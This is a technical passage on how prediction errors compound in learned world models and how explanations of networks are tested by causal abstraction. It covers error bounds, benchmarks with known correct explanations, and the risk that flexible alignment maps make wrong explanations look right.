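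*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) describes equilibrium models as compressed representations of the underlying dynamics. How much the compression discards depends on whether the system has time to settle. A 15-step rollout that ends in a crash has no equilibrium to describe, and the timing is most of what one wants to explain, so the variables need a time index. A network that repeats an internal computation until its state stops changing is better suited to an equilibrium model. For such a network, "the plan depends on the value estimate and the value estimate depends on the plan" can be a correct causal account, as long as the experimenter tests it by holding one of the two fixed and letting the other settle.

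## Theory: how errors grow along a rollout

In a trained network, the one-step condition will usually hold only approximately. The high-level rule $G$ predicts a next value of $C$ slightly different from the network's, and the high-level model starts the following step from that prediction. Its error at the horizon therefore depends on the size of each new mismatch and on how much later steps amplify or shrink earlier ones.

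### The recursion

Let $c_k = \tau(h_k)$ be the value of the variable in the network's own rollout at step $k$, and let $\hat c_k$ be the value that the high-level model predicts under the same actions. The error $e_k = \|\hat c_k - c_k\|$ is the distance between them. To bound the next error, consider a third value, $G(c_k, a_k)$, which the rule would give if it started the step from the network's value. By the triangle inequality,

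$$e_{k+1} \le \|G(\hat c_k, a_k) - G(c_k, a_k)\| + \|G(c_k, a_k) - c_{k+1}\|$$

In the first term, the same rule acts on two different values. The expansion factor $L$, also known as a Lipschitz constant, is the most by which one step can multiply such a difference, so this term is at most $L e_k$. The second term is the one-step mismatch between the rule and the network. If it never exceeds $\varepsilon$, then

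$$e_{k+1} \le L e_k + \varepsilon$$

and after $H$ steps

$$e_H \le L^H e_0 + \varepsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) = L^H e_0 + \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1},$$

where $e_0$ is the error in reading the starting state. When $L = 1$ the sum is simply $H\varepsilon$.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a perfect reading of the starting state, and the 15 steps of a DreamerV3 rollout, the bound is about 0.08 if $L = 0.9$, 0.15 if $L = 1$, and 0.72 if $L = 1.2$. At $L = 1.2$, the mismatch from the first step contributes 0.13 and that from the final step only 0.01. At $L = 0.9$, the bound stays below 0.1 however long the rollout is. A starting error of 0.01 would add 0.002, 0.01 and 0.15 to these three bounds, respectively.

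In the time-to-impact example, suppose the car's speed rises by 0.1 per step, so that "subtract one" is nearly right. The car moves from $(6, 2)$ to $(4, 2.1)$ and then to $(1.9, 2.2)$, so $c$ goes from 3 to 1.905 to 0.864. The rule predicts 2 and then 1, which is 0.095 too high after one step and 0.136 too high after two. Applied to the true value of 1.905, the rule gives 0.905, so the local error of the second step is 0.041. Subtracting one from two numbers leaves their difference unchanged, so $L = 1$ and the two local errors add up exactly to 0.136.

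*SkyJEPA* (2026), which presents a world model for small drones, compares these two kinds of error. Its compounding ratio is the error of a free-running rollout divided by the error of the same model when given the true state at every step. For the car, the ratio at the second step is 0.136 / 0.041, or about 3.3. A ratio above 1 therefore means that errors accumulate, but not necessarily that the dynamics magnify them.

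### Early results on compounding error

Research on learned dynamics models also arrived at this recursion, while trying to explain why agents planned badly with models that seemed accurate. Talvitie (2016), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the problem with a simple video game in which a spaceship shoots at three targets, each with a bullseye that moves back and forth. The model predicts each frame from the previous one alone, so it can't predict which way a centred bullseye will move, though it can predict everything else perfectly. Once it gets a bullseye wrong, the resulting frame is unlike any in its training data, and predictions from that frame contain more errors. After a few steps, the targets tend to disappear from the predicted frames.

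Talvitie compares this model with another that makes the same one-step errors on real frames but still predicts reasonably from a faulty frame. The second model's rollouts remain useful for planning. In the recursion, the two models have the same $\varepsilon$ along real trajectories but differ in $L$. Talvitie's earlier method, Hallucinated Replay (2014), addresses $L$ by training a model to predict the real next state from its own mistaken one.

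Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved the summed bound for models with random transitions. They describe it as a generalisation of a slightly looser result that Venkatraman and colleagues published in 2015 for the deterministic case. Their $L$ is the smaller of the model's expansion factor and the environment's, because the error can be split using either the model's prediction from the real state or the environment's transition from the imagined state.

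The choice of expansion factor affects where a tester has to measure the one-step error. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the environment's factor, which requires a bound on the error at every state the imagined rollout visits. Recordings don't supply that bound, and an imagined state may not correspond to anything in the environment. *ATLAS* (2026) uses the learned model's factor instead, which requires the error only along real trajectories. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) adds that this second version doesn't assume that the encoded states follow an exact rule of their own. That makes it the right version for causal abstraction, because a variable that isn't closed has no exact rule, and any failure of closure becomes part of $\varepsilon$.

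Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained networks to predict single steps of randomly generated linear systems with three state variables, then rolled the networks out to measure how the error grew. The error soon levelled off when the system was stable, but grew too fast to plot when it was unstable. On these systems and on simulated robots, the dynamics of the system affected the error more than the form of the model did. These results agree with the recursion, which predicts exponential growth only for $L > 1$, although people often speak as if every learned model's error grew exponentially.

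### Two errors with the same algebra

Nothing in the derivation requires the two sequences to be an explanation and a network. They can equally be a network and its environment.

| | Explanation error | World-model error |
|---|---|---|
| Reference sequence | $\tau(h_k)$ in the network's rollout | states of the environment |
| Approximation | values from the high-level rule $G$ | states from the network's update $F$ |
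| $e_0$ | misreading the variable in the starting hidden state | misrepresenting the environment's starting state |
| $\varepsilon$ | one-step mismatch between $G$ and the network | one-step mismatch between the network and the environment |
| $L$ | expansion factor of $G$ | expansion factor of $F$ |

If the tester compares a world model's rollout with encoded observations and starts the rollout from the same encoding, the initial error $e_0$ is zero by construction, even if the encoder missed information.

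The two errors can grow at different rates in the same rollout. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 for both, the network has $L = 1.2$, and the explanation is "subtract one", with $L = 1$. After 15 steps, the bounds are 0.72 for the network's error about the world and 0.15 for the explanation's error about the network, each in its own units. The explanation may therefore still predict the network accurately long after the network's predictions of the environment have become inaccurate.

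These errors can also cancel. Suppose real cars move at constant speed, but the network has wrongly learned that they speed up by 0.1 per step. "Subtract one" is then exactly right about the environment but wrong about the network. After two steps from $(6, 2)$, the explanation differs from the network by 0.136, and the network differs from the world by the same amount. A researcher who checked the explanation's forecasts against real crashes would still find no error.

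In both columns, $\varepsilon$ has to cover the interventions under test, and data from ordinary behaviour may underestimate it. For world models, Song and Cai (2027) prove in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* that more recordings of the same kind can't fix this when a hidden factor influences both the recorded agent's action and what happened next. For explanations, the problem arises when an edit falls outside the range of ordinary rollouts.

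### Capture error and transition error

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, gives a version of the bound that keeps the error at the start separate from the errors made later. Let $q$ be a quantity of interest, such as the speed of a simulated runner, and let $\hat q$ be the value read from the world model's rollout. With $r$ for the residual terms, the inequality is

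$$\|\hat q_H - q_H\| \le B\,P_{0:H}\,\varepsilon_{\text{cap}} + \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} B\,P_{t+1:H}\,(\varepsilon_t + r_t) + r_q, \qquad P_{s:H} = L_s L_{s+1} \cdots L_{H-1}$$

The capture error, $\varepsilon_{\text{cap}}$, is the error in reading the relevant information from the model's starting state. The transition error, $\varepsilon_t$, is the error that the model's update adds at step $t$. Each $L_j$ is the environment's expansion factor at one step, and $P$ is the product of these factors over all the steps after an error occurs. $B$ converts an error in the final state into an error in $q$, and the residuals account for what the chosen summary of the environment leaves out. If every $L_j$ is the same, $B$ is 1 and the residuals are zero, this is the earlier sum with $e_0 = \varepsilon_{\text{cap}}$.

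Using a separate factor for each step matters when some steps are less stable than others. Suppose a three-step rollout has factors of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, an initial capture error of 0.1, and a transition error of 0.02 at each step. The capture error passes through all three factors and contributes 0.075, while the transition errors contribute $0.02 \times (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 0.04$. If the order is reversed, so that the unstable step comes last, the capture error still contributes 0.075, but the transition errors contribute $0.02 \times (1.5 + 1.5 + 1) = 0.08$. An unstable step late in a rollout, such as a near-collision, can therefore magnify errors from many earlier steps, whereas at the start it magnifies only the capture error.

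Vakalis uses the inequality to decide the order of testing, and the experiments follow it. The tester first checks that $q$ can be read correctly at the start, because otherwise a wrong value at the horizon is weak evidence about the model's transitions. The same order suits tests of an explanation. If $\tau$ misreads the time to impact in $h_0$, the high-level model starts from the wrong number, and its later failures are no evidence against the rule "subtract one". Vakalis adds that a small error in $q$ doesn't guarantee good returns, because a tiny difference can make a planner switch between two nearly equal actions.

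### Why the bounds are loose

The recursion assumes that all mismatches are in the same direction, that each is as large as possible, and that each step amplifies the existing error by the largest possible factor. Asadi and colleagues show that their bound is tight for deterministic linear models, so these conditions can all hold at once, but they rarely hold in practice.

Mismatches with opposite signs partly cancel. If the car speeds up by 0.1 in the first step and slows down by 0.1 in the second, it moves from $(6, 2)$ to $(4, 2.1)$ to $(1.9, 2)$. The final time to impact is 0.95, so the rule's prediction of 1 is off by only 0.05. The local errors were $+0.095$ and $-0.045$, and a bound that ignores signs would allow an error of 0.14. *Beyond a single latent space* assumes no such cancellation, so it warns that its bound can be conservative.

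If the mismatches at different steps are independent and average zero, they partly cancel, and the typical error falls further below the worst case as the horizon grows. For one variable with linear dynamics and mismatches of typical size 0.01, the typical error after 15 steps is about 0.02 at $L = 0.9$, 0.04 at $L = 1$ and 0.23 at $L = 1.2$, compared with worst cases of 0.08, 0.15 and 0.72. Systematic biases do not cancel in this way. For example, "subtract one" always overestimates the time left for an accelerating car.

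The average mismatch can replace the largest one if only the average error at the horizon matters and the average is taken over the right trajectories. Averaging $L$, however, can underestimate the error. Suppose half of all rollouts have $L = 1$ and the other half have $L = 1.4$. The average factor is 1.2, which would multiply a starting error by 15 over 15 steps. But the error stays unchanged in the first half and is multiplied by 156 in the second, so on average it is multiplied by 78.

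Measures of explanation error involve a similar choice. In *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023) take the largest error over all the interventions considered. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) note in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* that other measures take an average, which is easier to estimate from samples. The average describes a typical rollout better, but it can hide the few in which the car crashes.

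A single expansion factor is also a crude summary of a network that stretches some differences and shrinks others. Suppose that errors in two numbers, $u$ and $w$, evolve by

$$u' = 0.5u + w, \qquad w' = 0.5w$$

Both errors eventually die away because the system's eigenvalues are 0.5. But an error in $w$ first spills over into $u$, and one step can lengthen the combined error by a factor of $L = 1.21$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the recursion gives an error bound of 0.76 after 15 steps, whereas following the effect of each mismatch separately gives a bound of about 0.053. Measuring $w$ in units a tenth of the size, which makes its numbers ten times larger, also helps by reducing $L$ to 0.55. The units of a learned hidden state are arbitrary, so a value of $L$ means little unless the distance used to compute it is also given.

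Over long horizons the bounds can become useless. Asadi and colleagues extend theirs to the infinite discounted return, where the error is at most

$$\frac{\gamma K \varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L)}$$

if rewards change by at most $K$ per unit of distance and $\gamma L < 1$. Take DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, with $K = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. At $L = 0.9$ the bound is 32. At $L = 1$ it is about 1,100, although with rewards between 0 and 1 the return itself can't exceed 333. Above $L = 1.003$ there is no bound at all. DreamerV3's short rollouts avoid this, but the formula doesn't cover the errors of its critic.

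Predicting the endpoint directly also avoids compounding. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) compares a recursive rollout with a model that maps the starting state and the whole action sequence to the final state. The direct model has the better bound whenever its single error is smaller than the recursive sum. In the 15-step example, that means an error below 0.72 at $L = 1.2$, or below 0.08 at $L = 0.9$. Similarly, a high-level rule that covers $k$ steps at once adds one mismatch instead of $k$.

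### Noise and collisions

When the environment or the model is random, two rollouts can differ without either being wrong. Talvitie proves this with a coin that is flipped once and then stays as it landed. Even with a perfect model, the environment and the model get different faces in half of all paired runs. In those runs, the model predicts the face it sampled at the next step, and the comparison counts this as an error. The same problem affects any method that compares one sampled rollout with another.

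One remedy is to compare distributions, but the result depends on how distance is measured. Asadi and colleagues consider an environment that adds or subtracts $c_1$ at random and a model that adds or subtracts $c_2$. If the two numbers differ, the possible outcomes don't overlap. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is then infinite, and total variation, which measures how much probability two distributions place differently, equals 1 however close the outcomes are. The Wasserstein distance, the least average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, equals $|c_1 - c_2|$, so it is the only one of the three that is small when the outcomes are close but not equal.

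The other remedy is to give both runs the same random draws. An experimenter can do this for explanation error by fixing the network's sampled codes. But nobody can replay a physical environment's chance events, so tests of world-model error usually have to compare distributions or averages.

Collisions can also make the bound very loose. Asadi and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid, where an obstacle can block the move from one of two neighbouring positions and leave them two squares apart, so $L = 2$. Over 15 steps with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the recursion then gives an error bound of 328 squares, even on a grid ten squares wide. Almost all moves preserve distances, but the bound applies $L = 2$ at every step. In continuous space, one of two almost identical states can lead to a collision while the other does not, so there may be no finite $L$. *Beyond Myopic World Models*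 describes expansion as the norm in chaotic systems and in robotic manipulation that involves contact.

For a yes-or-no outcome, whether an error moves the prediction across a threshold matters more than how large the error is. Suppose the speed rises by 0.1 per step. From $(6, 2)$, the car hits the wall in its third step, as "subtract one" predicts. From $(6.2, 2)$, the car has 2.1 units left after two steps and a speed of 2.2, so it again crashes in the third step, but the rule now gives a time to impact of 1.1 and predicts a crash in the fourth. The error after two steps is nearly the same in both cases, 0.136 in the first and 0.145 in the second. If the fractional part of $c$ is equally likely to take any value, an error of this size puts the crash in the wrong step about 14 per cent of the time.

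### Contraction and deliberate edits

A network with $L < 1$ is contracting, meaning that any two of its states draw closer under the same actions. Old errors fade, and the bound levels off at $\varepsilon/(1 - L)$. But deliberate edits fade in the same way. If we run the network once with an edit and once without, the difference between the runs obeys the recursion with $\varepsilon = 0$, because the same update produces both. After 15 steps, an edit of size 1 has shrunk to at most about 0.21 at $L = 0.9$ and 0.00003 at $L = 0.5$.

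An experimenter who makes a one-shot edit and finds no effect 15 steps later can't conclude that the network ignores the edited variable, because the effect may have been real but brief. Late steps can also make bad explanations look accurate, since in a contracting network any explanation that predicts "no lasting effect" will eventually be right. A fair test also includes the first few steps and compares the explanation with the prediction that the edit does nothing.

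A network that contracts in every direction can't remember anything indefinitely, because two states that differ only in the remembered value have to stay apart. Suppose one unit keeps its value and another halves its value at each step. After ten steps, an error of 0.1 in the first unit is still 0.1, while the same error in the second has fallen to about 0.0001. We can't tell from the overall $L$, which is 1, that edits to the second unit fade or that mistakes in the first persist.

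An additive intervention cancels out of the difference between two runs, so it leaves $L$ unchanged at any given state, and Beretta expects the error bound to stay the same too. But in a network, the addition can lead to states where both $L$ and the one-step mismatch are larger. Holding a variable at its correct value reduces error because it resets that variable's error to zero at each step.

The actor can also change the expansion factor. Suppose the update is $x' = x + a$. With a fixed sequence of actions, $L = 1$. If the actor instead chooses $a = -0.5x$, the update becomes $x' = 0.5x$ and errors halve at every step. If it chooses $a = -2.5x$, the update becomes $x' = -1.5x$ and errors grow by 50% at every step. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) accordingly bounds the error in return with a factor that depends on both the model and the policy.

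*Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (Bhand and Joshi, 2026) measured expansion in small recurrent models. Bhand and Joshi took random pairs of held-out states, ran the model for 20 steps from each, and recorded the ratio of the final distance between them to the initial distance. On videos of drifting digits, the 95th percentile of this ratio was about 5. When they also trained the model to make its multi-step predictions agree with encodings of later frames, it fell to about 1. The same training lowered it from 2.5 to 1.7 on a simulated pendulum, and left it near 3 on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. Adding noise to the digit model's transitions during training raised the ratio roughly in proportion to the noise.

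These ratios cover 20 steps. If the growth is spread evenly, a ratio of 5 means about 8 per cent per step and 1.7 means less than 3 per cent, so $L = 1.2$ would be extreme for these models. However, the pairs were not close neighbours, and small errors may grow faster than large distances do. Getting the ratio below 1 also did not seem to matter much. On the digit videos, even the weakest consistency training cut the prediction error at step 20 from 0.365 to 0.177, and the error stayed there with stronger training, although the average ratio remained slightly above 1 at every setting. Bhand and Joshi do not claim that contraction improves planning, and report that their pendulum test suggests the opposite.

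### Adding levels instead of steps

Errors also accumulate when a researcher simplifies an explanation in stages, for example from a network to a model with ten variables and then to one with two. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) proves that, with a suitable measure of error, the total error is at most the sum of the errors of the stages. The paper uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which reflects how well an observer could tell from one sample which of two distributions it came from. The distance runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap.

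The Kullback–Leibler divergence doesn't have this property. In their example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. One simplification drops the influence of the second air conditioner, and another then drops the influence of the first. With both air conditioners at their highest setting, the divergences for the two stages are 0.22 and 0.39, but the divergence between the original and final models is 1.52, which is more than the sum of the two. The corresponding Jensen–Shannon distances are 0.2 and 0.22 for the stages and 0.37 overall, which is less than the sum of the two.

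Errors add across levels because passing two distributions through the same further process can't make them easier to tell apart. In the recursion, this means every translation between levels has an expansion factor of at most 1. A translation can, however, increase the Wasserstein distance. In an example from Rischel and Weichwald, a translation moves two outcomes from one unit apart to two units apart, which doubles the error. With the Wasserstein distance, errors add across levels only if no translation stretches distances.

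Their result about processes also applies to time steps. If a world model's one-step predictions are never more than 0.01 from the truth in Jensen–Shannon distance, the distance after 15 steps is at most 0.15, whatever the dynamics. This linear bound is consistent with the exponential growth at $L = 1.2$ because, for a deterministic model, any mismatch gives the maximum distance of 1 in a single step, which makes the bound uninformative. The bound becomes useful when predictions are spread out enough to overlap with the true distribution, as they can be for a model that samples discrete codes.

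*The Perception-Physics Paradox* (Yao, Polesello and colleagues, 2026) derives linear growth in a different way, for image encoders applied to tropical cyclones. After an intervention on the physical state, the error in the decoded change is at most a fixed read-out error plus an amount proportional to the elapsed time. The bound has no expansion factor $L$ because it compares the physical system with encodings of the same system as it evolves. A bound for a world model that runs on its own predictions would include $L$ again.

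Rischel and Weichwald also distinguish a model's error relative to another model from its error relative to reality. For an explanation of a world model, the environment is the bottom level, the world model the middle and the explanation the top. If the interventions correspond at all three levels, the explanation's error relative to the environment is at most the sum of its error relative to the world model and the world model's error relative to the environment. This sum is only an upper bound, and a simplified model can be closer to reality than the model it simplifies. For example, "subtract one" was closer to reality than the network it simplified, which wrongly expected cars to accelerate.

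## Tests on systems whose correct explanation is known

Researchers don't know the correct explanation of a trained world model in advance. When a proposed explanation scores well, it may be right, or wrong explanations may score well too. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities on systems they already understand by introducing errors into a correct explanation and checking whether its score gets worse.

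Méloux and colleagues built a benchmark of ten simulated systems, each with an accepted explanation and one or more broken versions of it. The systems include logic circuits, the MOS 6502 (the processor in several early home computers), diffusing heat, a gas of 128 particles, and a population of predators and prey. They then tested which of more than thirty measures distinguish the accepted explanations from the broken ones.

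### Predators, prey and a hidden resource

In the predator–prey system, the detailed model tracks individual animals and computes births, kills and deaths at each step from per-animal probabilities. The explanation is the Lotka–Volterra equations, which involve only the number of prey, $x$, and the number of predators, $y$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha x - \beta xy, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \delta xy - \eta y$$

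Prey multiply at rate $\alpha$ and predators die at rate $\eta$. Encounters remove prey and add predators. Méloux and colleagues fitted the four constants to the simplest version of the simulation, in which animals have no location and don't age, and reproduction isn't random. Both models run for 50 steps, and the alignment map just counts the animals. The explanation has variables for the starting and final populations but none for the steps between, so the benchmark tests it as a single 50-step rule.

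One broken version sets the prey's growth rate 1.5 times too high in the equations. Others keep the equations and change the simulation, by placing the animals on a 20-by-20 grid or giving them finite lifespans. A subtler version adds a resource, $r$, that the explanation leaves out. The simulation multiplies the final number of prey by $1 + \kappa r$, where $\kappa$ is zero in the correct version and positive in the broken one. In the broken version, $r$ stays at zero unless someone changes it. With $\kappa = 0.5$, setting $r$ to 2 would double the final number of prey, which the Lotka–Volterra equations could not explain.

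Several of the candidate measures compare whole population curves. They use the distance between the curves, the same distance after stretching one curve in time to fit the other, the frequencies the curves contain, or how well the equations predict the next change. These measures may detect a wrong growth rate, because it alters the curves. In the hidden resource case, they can't distinguish the correct version from the broken one, because both produce the same curves in ordinary runs, no matter how many runs are collected.

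### The Causal Abstraction Error

The measure that Méloux and colleagues propose, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), averages the disagreement between explanation and system over a sample of interventions:

$$\text{CAE} = \mathbb{E}_i\Big[D\big(\text{explanation under } \omega(i),\ \tau(\text{system under } i)\big)\Big]$$

As before, $\omega(i)$ is the high-level counterpart of the intervention $i$, and $\tau$ is the alignment map. $D$ measures difference, for example as squared error, or as a distance between distributions if the outcomes are random. The top-down version of the procedure picks a random subset of the explanation's variables, gives them random values, and finds a detailed state that matches. The bottom-up version changes the detailed state at random and translates the change into the explanation's variables. Both versions give a value of zero for exactly the same explanations,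 but one may find an error sooner. In a gene network with added noise, the top-down version reliably detected the problem after 25 to 30 interventions, and the bottom-up version took longer.

The CAE also includes perturbations of the variables that the explanation leaves out. Leaving a variable out implies that it has no effect, so each of these perturbations is matched with no change to the explanation, and any change it causes in the translated output counts as error. Including these perturbations raises the CAE for the hidden-resource model from close to 0 to close to 1.

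Another benchmark example shows why the omitted variables need independent perturbations. The explanation is a chain of binary variables in which $x$ sets $m$ and $m$ sets $y$. The broken system has two extra binary variables, $a$ and $b$, and sets $y$ to 1 if $m$ is 1 or if exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1. In ordinary runs $a$ and $b$ are equal, so they don't affect $y$. Flipping both keeps them equal, but flipping $a$ alone sets $y$ to 1 even when $m$ is 0.

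An explanation of a world model usually omits most of the hidden state, which implies that most of the hidden state doesn't matter to the behavior being explained. The benchmark tests omitted continuous variables by overwriting them with Gaussian noise. In a learned network, it would be less disruptive to copy their values from another run, as in an interchange intervention.

### What interchange interventions miss

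Méloux and colleagues designed six small tests to isolate particular mistakes. Interchange intervention accuracy detected only two of the mistakes, while the CAE detected all six. In one test that interchange intervention accuracy failed, the system computes $m = 2x$ and then $z = m + 3$, while the broken explanation has $m = 3x$ and $z = \tfrac{2}{3}m + 3$. Both give $z = 2x + 3$, and their outputs still match when $m$ in each is swapped for its value from another input.

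For a source input of $x = 3$, the system computes $m = 6$, and swapping that value into another run gives $z = 9$. The explanation computes $m = 9$, and swapping that into a run of the explanation also gives $z = 9$. The two agree after every swap because each model receives a value it computed itself, and the experimenter compares only the outputs. Setting $m$ to 6 in both models exposes the mistake, since the system then gives 9 and the explanation gives 7. But this requires a map from states to values of $m$, and interchange interventions became popular partly because they don't need one.

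Two of the results are harder to understand. The accuracy also failed to detect that one explanation left out the arrow from $m$ to the output, even though swapping $m$ should reveal this. It did detect an error at values of $m$ that never arise in ordinary runs, even though ordinary swaps can't reach those values. Both results may depend on how the benchmark implements swaps.

### How strong the benchmark's evidence is

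For most systems, 30 sampled interventions were enough for the CAE to separate correct from broken explanations nearly every time. The gas needed more because its simulated pressure is noisy. These tests compared the scores of a broken explanation with those of one known to be correct. A researcher with a single candidate explanation of a world model has no known correct explanation to compare it with and must decide whether the raw score is low enough.

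Rare errors also take more interventions to find. Méloux and colleagues tested this with transformers compiled from a short program that ranks tokens, so the program is the exact explanation of the network. Their wrong explanation gave the first token the highest rank whenever it should have had the lowest, which happens in one of every $\ell$ sequences of length $\ell$. Detecting the error with 95 per cent probability took about $2.5\ell$ interventions, regardless of the network's internal complexity. At that rate, an error that occurs in one state out of a thousand, perhaps just before a collision, would take about 2,500 interventions to detect.

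In the gas simulation, each explanation was accurate only over a limited range of densities. At a density of 0.05 (in the simulation's units), the ideal gas law had an error of 0.02 when predicting pressure from volume and temperature. As the density rose, the particles interacted more and the error grew steadily. The Van der Waals equation, which corrects for particle size and attraction, remained accurate at higher densities, but above 0.45 both equations had errors close to 1. A single score for an explanation of a world model could similarly depend on which states the experimenter sampled.

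The ten systems provide limited evidence for perturbing omitted variables, because in most of them the explanation omits nothing that the test could perturb. Méloux and colleagues name the logic circuit and the gene network as exceptions, but they also describe the logic circuit as having no such variables. The case for perturbing omitted variables rests mainly on the hidden resource and the extra route through $a$ and $b$, where the reasoning is simple enough to be convincing without a large benchmark.

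### Alignment maps that fit anything

Méloux and colleagues built every alignment map by hand. For a trained network, researchers usually have to learn the map, and a flexible map can make a wrong explanation look right. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under five assumptions, for any network and any algorithm that performs the same task, there is an alignment map that gives the algorithm perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

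The assumptions are fairly mild:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text or digital images.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it.
- The network has enough units, computed in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The three-digit adder shows roughly how such a map can work. The input $(4, 5, 6)$ has its own hidden state, so an invertible map can assign that state a coordinate with the value 9, whether or not the network ever adds 4 and 5. When the experimenter swaps this coordinate into a run on $(1, 2, 3)$, the inverse map can return a hidden state that makes the network output 12, as the algorithm requires, in which case the map has done the addition.

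Experiments showed that gradient descent can find such maps. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of vectors have the same relation (both equal or both unequal). With linear maps, the accuracy for the expected algorithms fell sharply in the third layer, but this drop disappeared with non-linear maps (invertible neural networks). The linear result alone might suggest that the relevant variables are in the earlier layers. The most flexible of the non-linear maps also gave more than 80 per cent accuracy on networks with random, untrained weights.

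They then tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on untrained models of every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but the untrained models can't do it at all, so the experiments cover a case that the theorem does not.

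In practice, the maps had low accuracy on test sentences with names that had not appeared in their training data. One algorithm for the vector task, which copies the first vector into its intermediate variable, stayed near 50 per cent accuracy with all the maps in the main experiments. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting.

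### One map for every step, or one map each

The theorem allows a separate map at each layer. A rollout with a fixed sequence of actions resembles a deep network whose layers all share the same weights, so the theorem would allow a separate map at each step. This extension is an inference from the definitions of Sutter and colleagues, who experimented on feedforward networks and transformers. For a 128-dimensional hidden state, a single rotation shared across all steps has 8,128 adjustable angles, while 16 separate rotations, one for each state in a 15-step rollout, have 130,048.

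Requiring one map to serve every step rules out some explanations, however flexible the map is. Suppose the hidden state stops changing under a repeated action, so that $F(h^*, a) = h^*$. By the one-step condition,

$$G(\tau(h^*), a) = \tau(F(h^*, a)) = \tau(h^*),$$

so the high-level variable must stop changing too. A shared map can't turn this state into a countdown that is still falling. Separate maps can, by reading 5 from it at one step and 4 at the next. Likewise, if the hidden states repeat every four steps, the high-level values must do the same.

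This protection works only if states recur. They don't if the state contains a trace of every past action or a clock, like the one that made a shared map possible for the rotating pair. A very flexible shared map can then behave like a set of separate maps. A shared map is therefore most convincing if it is simple and still works on rollouts longer than those used to fit it.

### Restricting the map

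In later work, Méloux and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the Sutter paper, accept that a contrived map can still pass their tests. They list three partial safeguards: assigning each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables, perturbing the omitted variables, and intervening on several variables at once.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions does not show where in the system each high-level variable is. Assigning each variable its own group fixes its location. This does not by itself answer the theorem, however, because Sutter and colleagues also use separate groups, but form them after the flexible map has transformed the hidden state. Separate groups are an effective safeguard only if the experimenter also limits the transformation.

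The most common limit is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this choice to the question of which operations on a system should count as evidence. Neuroscientists also tend to use linear maps between brain activity and models, though some consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive and others consider linearity too restrictive. The paper adds that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) sets a tighter limit in its definition of a representation, allowing only linear maps that never lengthen a vector. In a contracting world model, a limit like this would stop the map from magnifying what little remains of an earlier difference.

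Sutter and colleagues recommend using linear maps if there is independent reason to expect a linear encoding, and otherwise comparing accuracy across maps of different complexity. In their language-model experiments, linear maps became more accurate roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible maps were near perfect throughout training. They found this suggestive but could not turn it into a formal argument for linearity. An easy control would be to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the map is just as accurate there, its accuracy on the trained network can't be evidence of anything the network learned.

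### When linear maps are too restrictive

Small recurrent networks are a clear exception to linear encoding. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine random tokens and then repeat them. GRUs are recurrent networks with learned gates that control how much of the state to overwrite. The natural explanation has one variable for each position in the sequence, and the question is how the network stores these variables in one hidden state.

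Large networks gave each position its own linear subspace. The smallest used the same directions for every position and distinguished positions by size. In a simplified version, the state after reading the tokens A, B and C is

$$h = A + 0.1\,B + 0.01\,C,$$

where each letter stands for that token's vector. The largest component determines the first output, A. The network then receives A as its next input and removes it from the state, which leaves B as the largest component. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion" representation. No linear subspace contains only the second token, because any direction that picks up B also picks up A and C.

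To test this account, they replaced a token by adding the new token's vector minus the old one's, scaled for the token's position. The table gives the percentage of edits after which the network produced the intended sequence.

| Units in the hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap a subspace for one token | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Swap subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
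| Add a scaled difference (onion) | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

A researcher who allowed only linear maps would conclude that the 64-unit network has no variables for the individual positions, although it repeats 97 per cent of sequences correctly. The onion edit also works in the largest networks (bottom row), which do have separate subspaces, so a successful edit doesn't show how a network encodes a variable.

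Csordás and colleagues made all these edits to the state at the end of the input, just before the network began to repeat the sequence. They did not test whether the same reading or edit works at each later step, after the network has removed some of the tokens.

### Networks that count

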